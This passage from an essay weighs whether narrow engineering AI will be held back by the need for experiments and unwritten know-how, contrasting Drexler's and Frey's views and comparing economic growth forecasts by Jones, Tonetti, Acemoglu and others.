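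Even so, nothing in the study suggests that AI tools widen the choice of problems by themselves. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) offers a possible explanation by treating AI as a better way to search combinations, which helps a great deal with design but less with coming up with questions. If that is right, a government or company that wants AI to help with neglected problems will have to choose those problems deliberately and pay someone to collect the data.

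### Drexler and Frey on experiments and know-how

In 1986 Drexler predicted that the need for experiments would slow automated engineering less than people might suppose. His wider argument distinguished science, whose discoveries nobody can predict, from engineering, which mostly applies known laws. An engineer doesn't need a new experiment to calculate whether a beam will hold. On this view, a fast designer with good models can do a lot of work before anyone has to build anything.

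*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also suggests ways to speed up the experiments that remain. An AI system could think harder to find a faster test that is just as reliable. It could run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several tests in one and separate the results afterwards. It might also design equipment that runs experiments faster. Engineers already do some of these things, so the open question is how much additional thinking would improve on current practice. Parallel tests help when the next step doesn't depend on the last result. They would not have helped Bardeen much, because nobody knew to test for trapped electrons until Shockley's device had failed.

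Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, takes the opposite view in *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?*, a 2026 essay in Arab News. He compares discovery to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a rubber seal failed in the cold, although its engines and software were excellent. Likewise, a medical breakthrough doesn't help patients if its developers can't get it through clinical trials, mass-produce it or win approval.

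Frey also argues that much of the knowledge that makes an industry work is never written down. He says Henry Ford's great achievement was less the design of the Model T than the way he organised its production. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union visited the factories because they could not learn what they needed from blueprints. Toyota's methods were hard to copy for the same reason. Someone could try to record this knowledge with cameras and sensors, but Frey thinks workers might not cooperate and European privacy law would hinder the effort.

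The history of electricity supports him. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but around 1920 electric motors still supplied only about half of the mechanical power in American factories. Factory owners first used one large motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. The motor was already a known device, but owners lacked experience with this kind of factory and a reason to scrap the one they had.

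Frey's examples show that the need for know-how slows the spread of a technology, but not that it prevents it. The visitors to Ford's factories did take mass production home. Frey is also arguing against the claim that general AI would be humanity's last invention, which is much stronger than the claim about narrow engineering AI. He expects AI to make expertise cheaper and experiments faster, and he thinks people and machines together will keep outperforming either alone. If he is right, the largest gains will come from dividing the work so that people set requirements and judge results, although those gains will arrive slowly.

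Drexler's own forecasts have suffered from the delays that Frey describes. A critic in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *How and why to read Drexler on AI* recalls that in 1995 Drexler predicted complete molecular assemblers by 2026. The critic adds that Drexler came last in an evaluation of seven futurists' predictions, though he had been right about a global hypertext system. The missed date is a reason to distrust his schedules, but it is weaker evidence against his claim about experiments, because until recently engineers had no AI that could design proteins well, and nobody funded a focused programme to build the assemblers.

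The two men may each be right about different technologies. Drexler's expectation has held up well for antennas and optical layouts, where known laws cover nearly everything that matters. Fusion and molecular manufacturing both still need measurements that haven't been made, and molecular manufacturing also has no factory where people could learn how to do it.

### Forecasts of automated research

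Current forecasts of what AI will do for research and growth differ enormously. Many of them don't depend on machines choosing their own problems.

Charles Jones holds that people will keep some essential tasks for a long time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that computers can calculate very quickly, but people still have to decide "what hypothesis to test". He thinks growth will speed up noticeably only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit overall output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of another of his essays, predicts large changes in particular industries but modest effects on total growth. It also suggests that AI could speed up medical research, because AI is good at using a vast body of knowledge to solve a well-defined problem. Better health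 would matter to people even if it added little to measured output.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two scenarios. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and income becomes infinite around 2060. In both, machines take over a growing share of research, but income explodes only after machines have taken over the last tasks that people do.

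The investor who writes as Bayesian Investor thinks even the fast simulation is too slow. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), he says the simulation shows growth rising to 13% by 2040. He expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider. An economy doubles in less than six years at 13% annual growth and in less than three at 30%.

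| Forecast | Does it presuppose autonomous invention? |
|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu (2024): AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade | No |
| Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024): the same calculation with other data gives 0.7 points | No |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern: growth of 2.5% by 2075 | No, because people still do some essential tasks |
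| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pattern: growth of 13% by 2040 | No, because the last human tasks go later |
| The same simulation: infinite income in around 2060 | Yes, if choosing problems and judging results are among the tasks |
| Bayesian Investor: growth of at least 30% by 2040 | Left open, though machines would have to do most research tasks |

The row for 13% growth is the most interesting for narrow engineering AI. If the simulation is even roughly right, an economy could change faster than any large country's ever has while people still do some of the essential work. However, the model has no separate category for choosing problems. It treats research as a collection of tasks that machines take over at different times, and the calculation doesn't depend on which tasks come last. The simulation therefore supports the bounded route if choosing problems is among the last tasks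 to be automated, but the same growth figures are also consistent with machines taking it over early and leaving people with laboratory work and permits.
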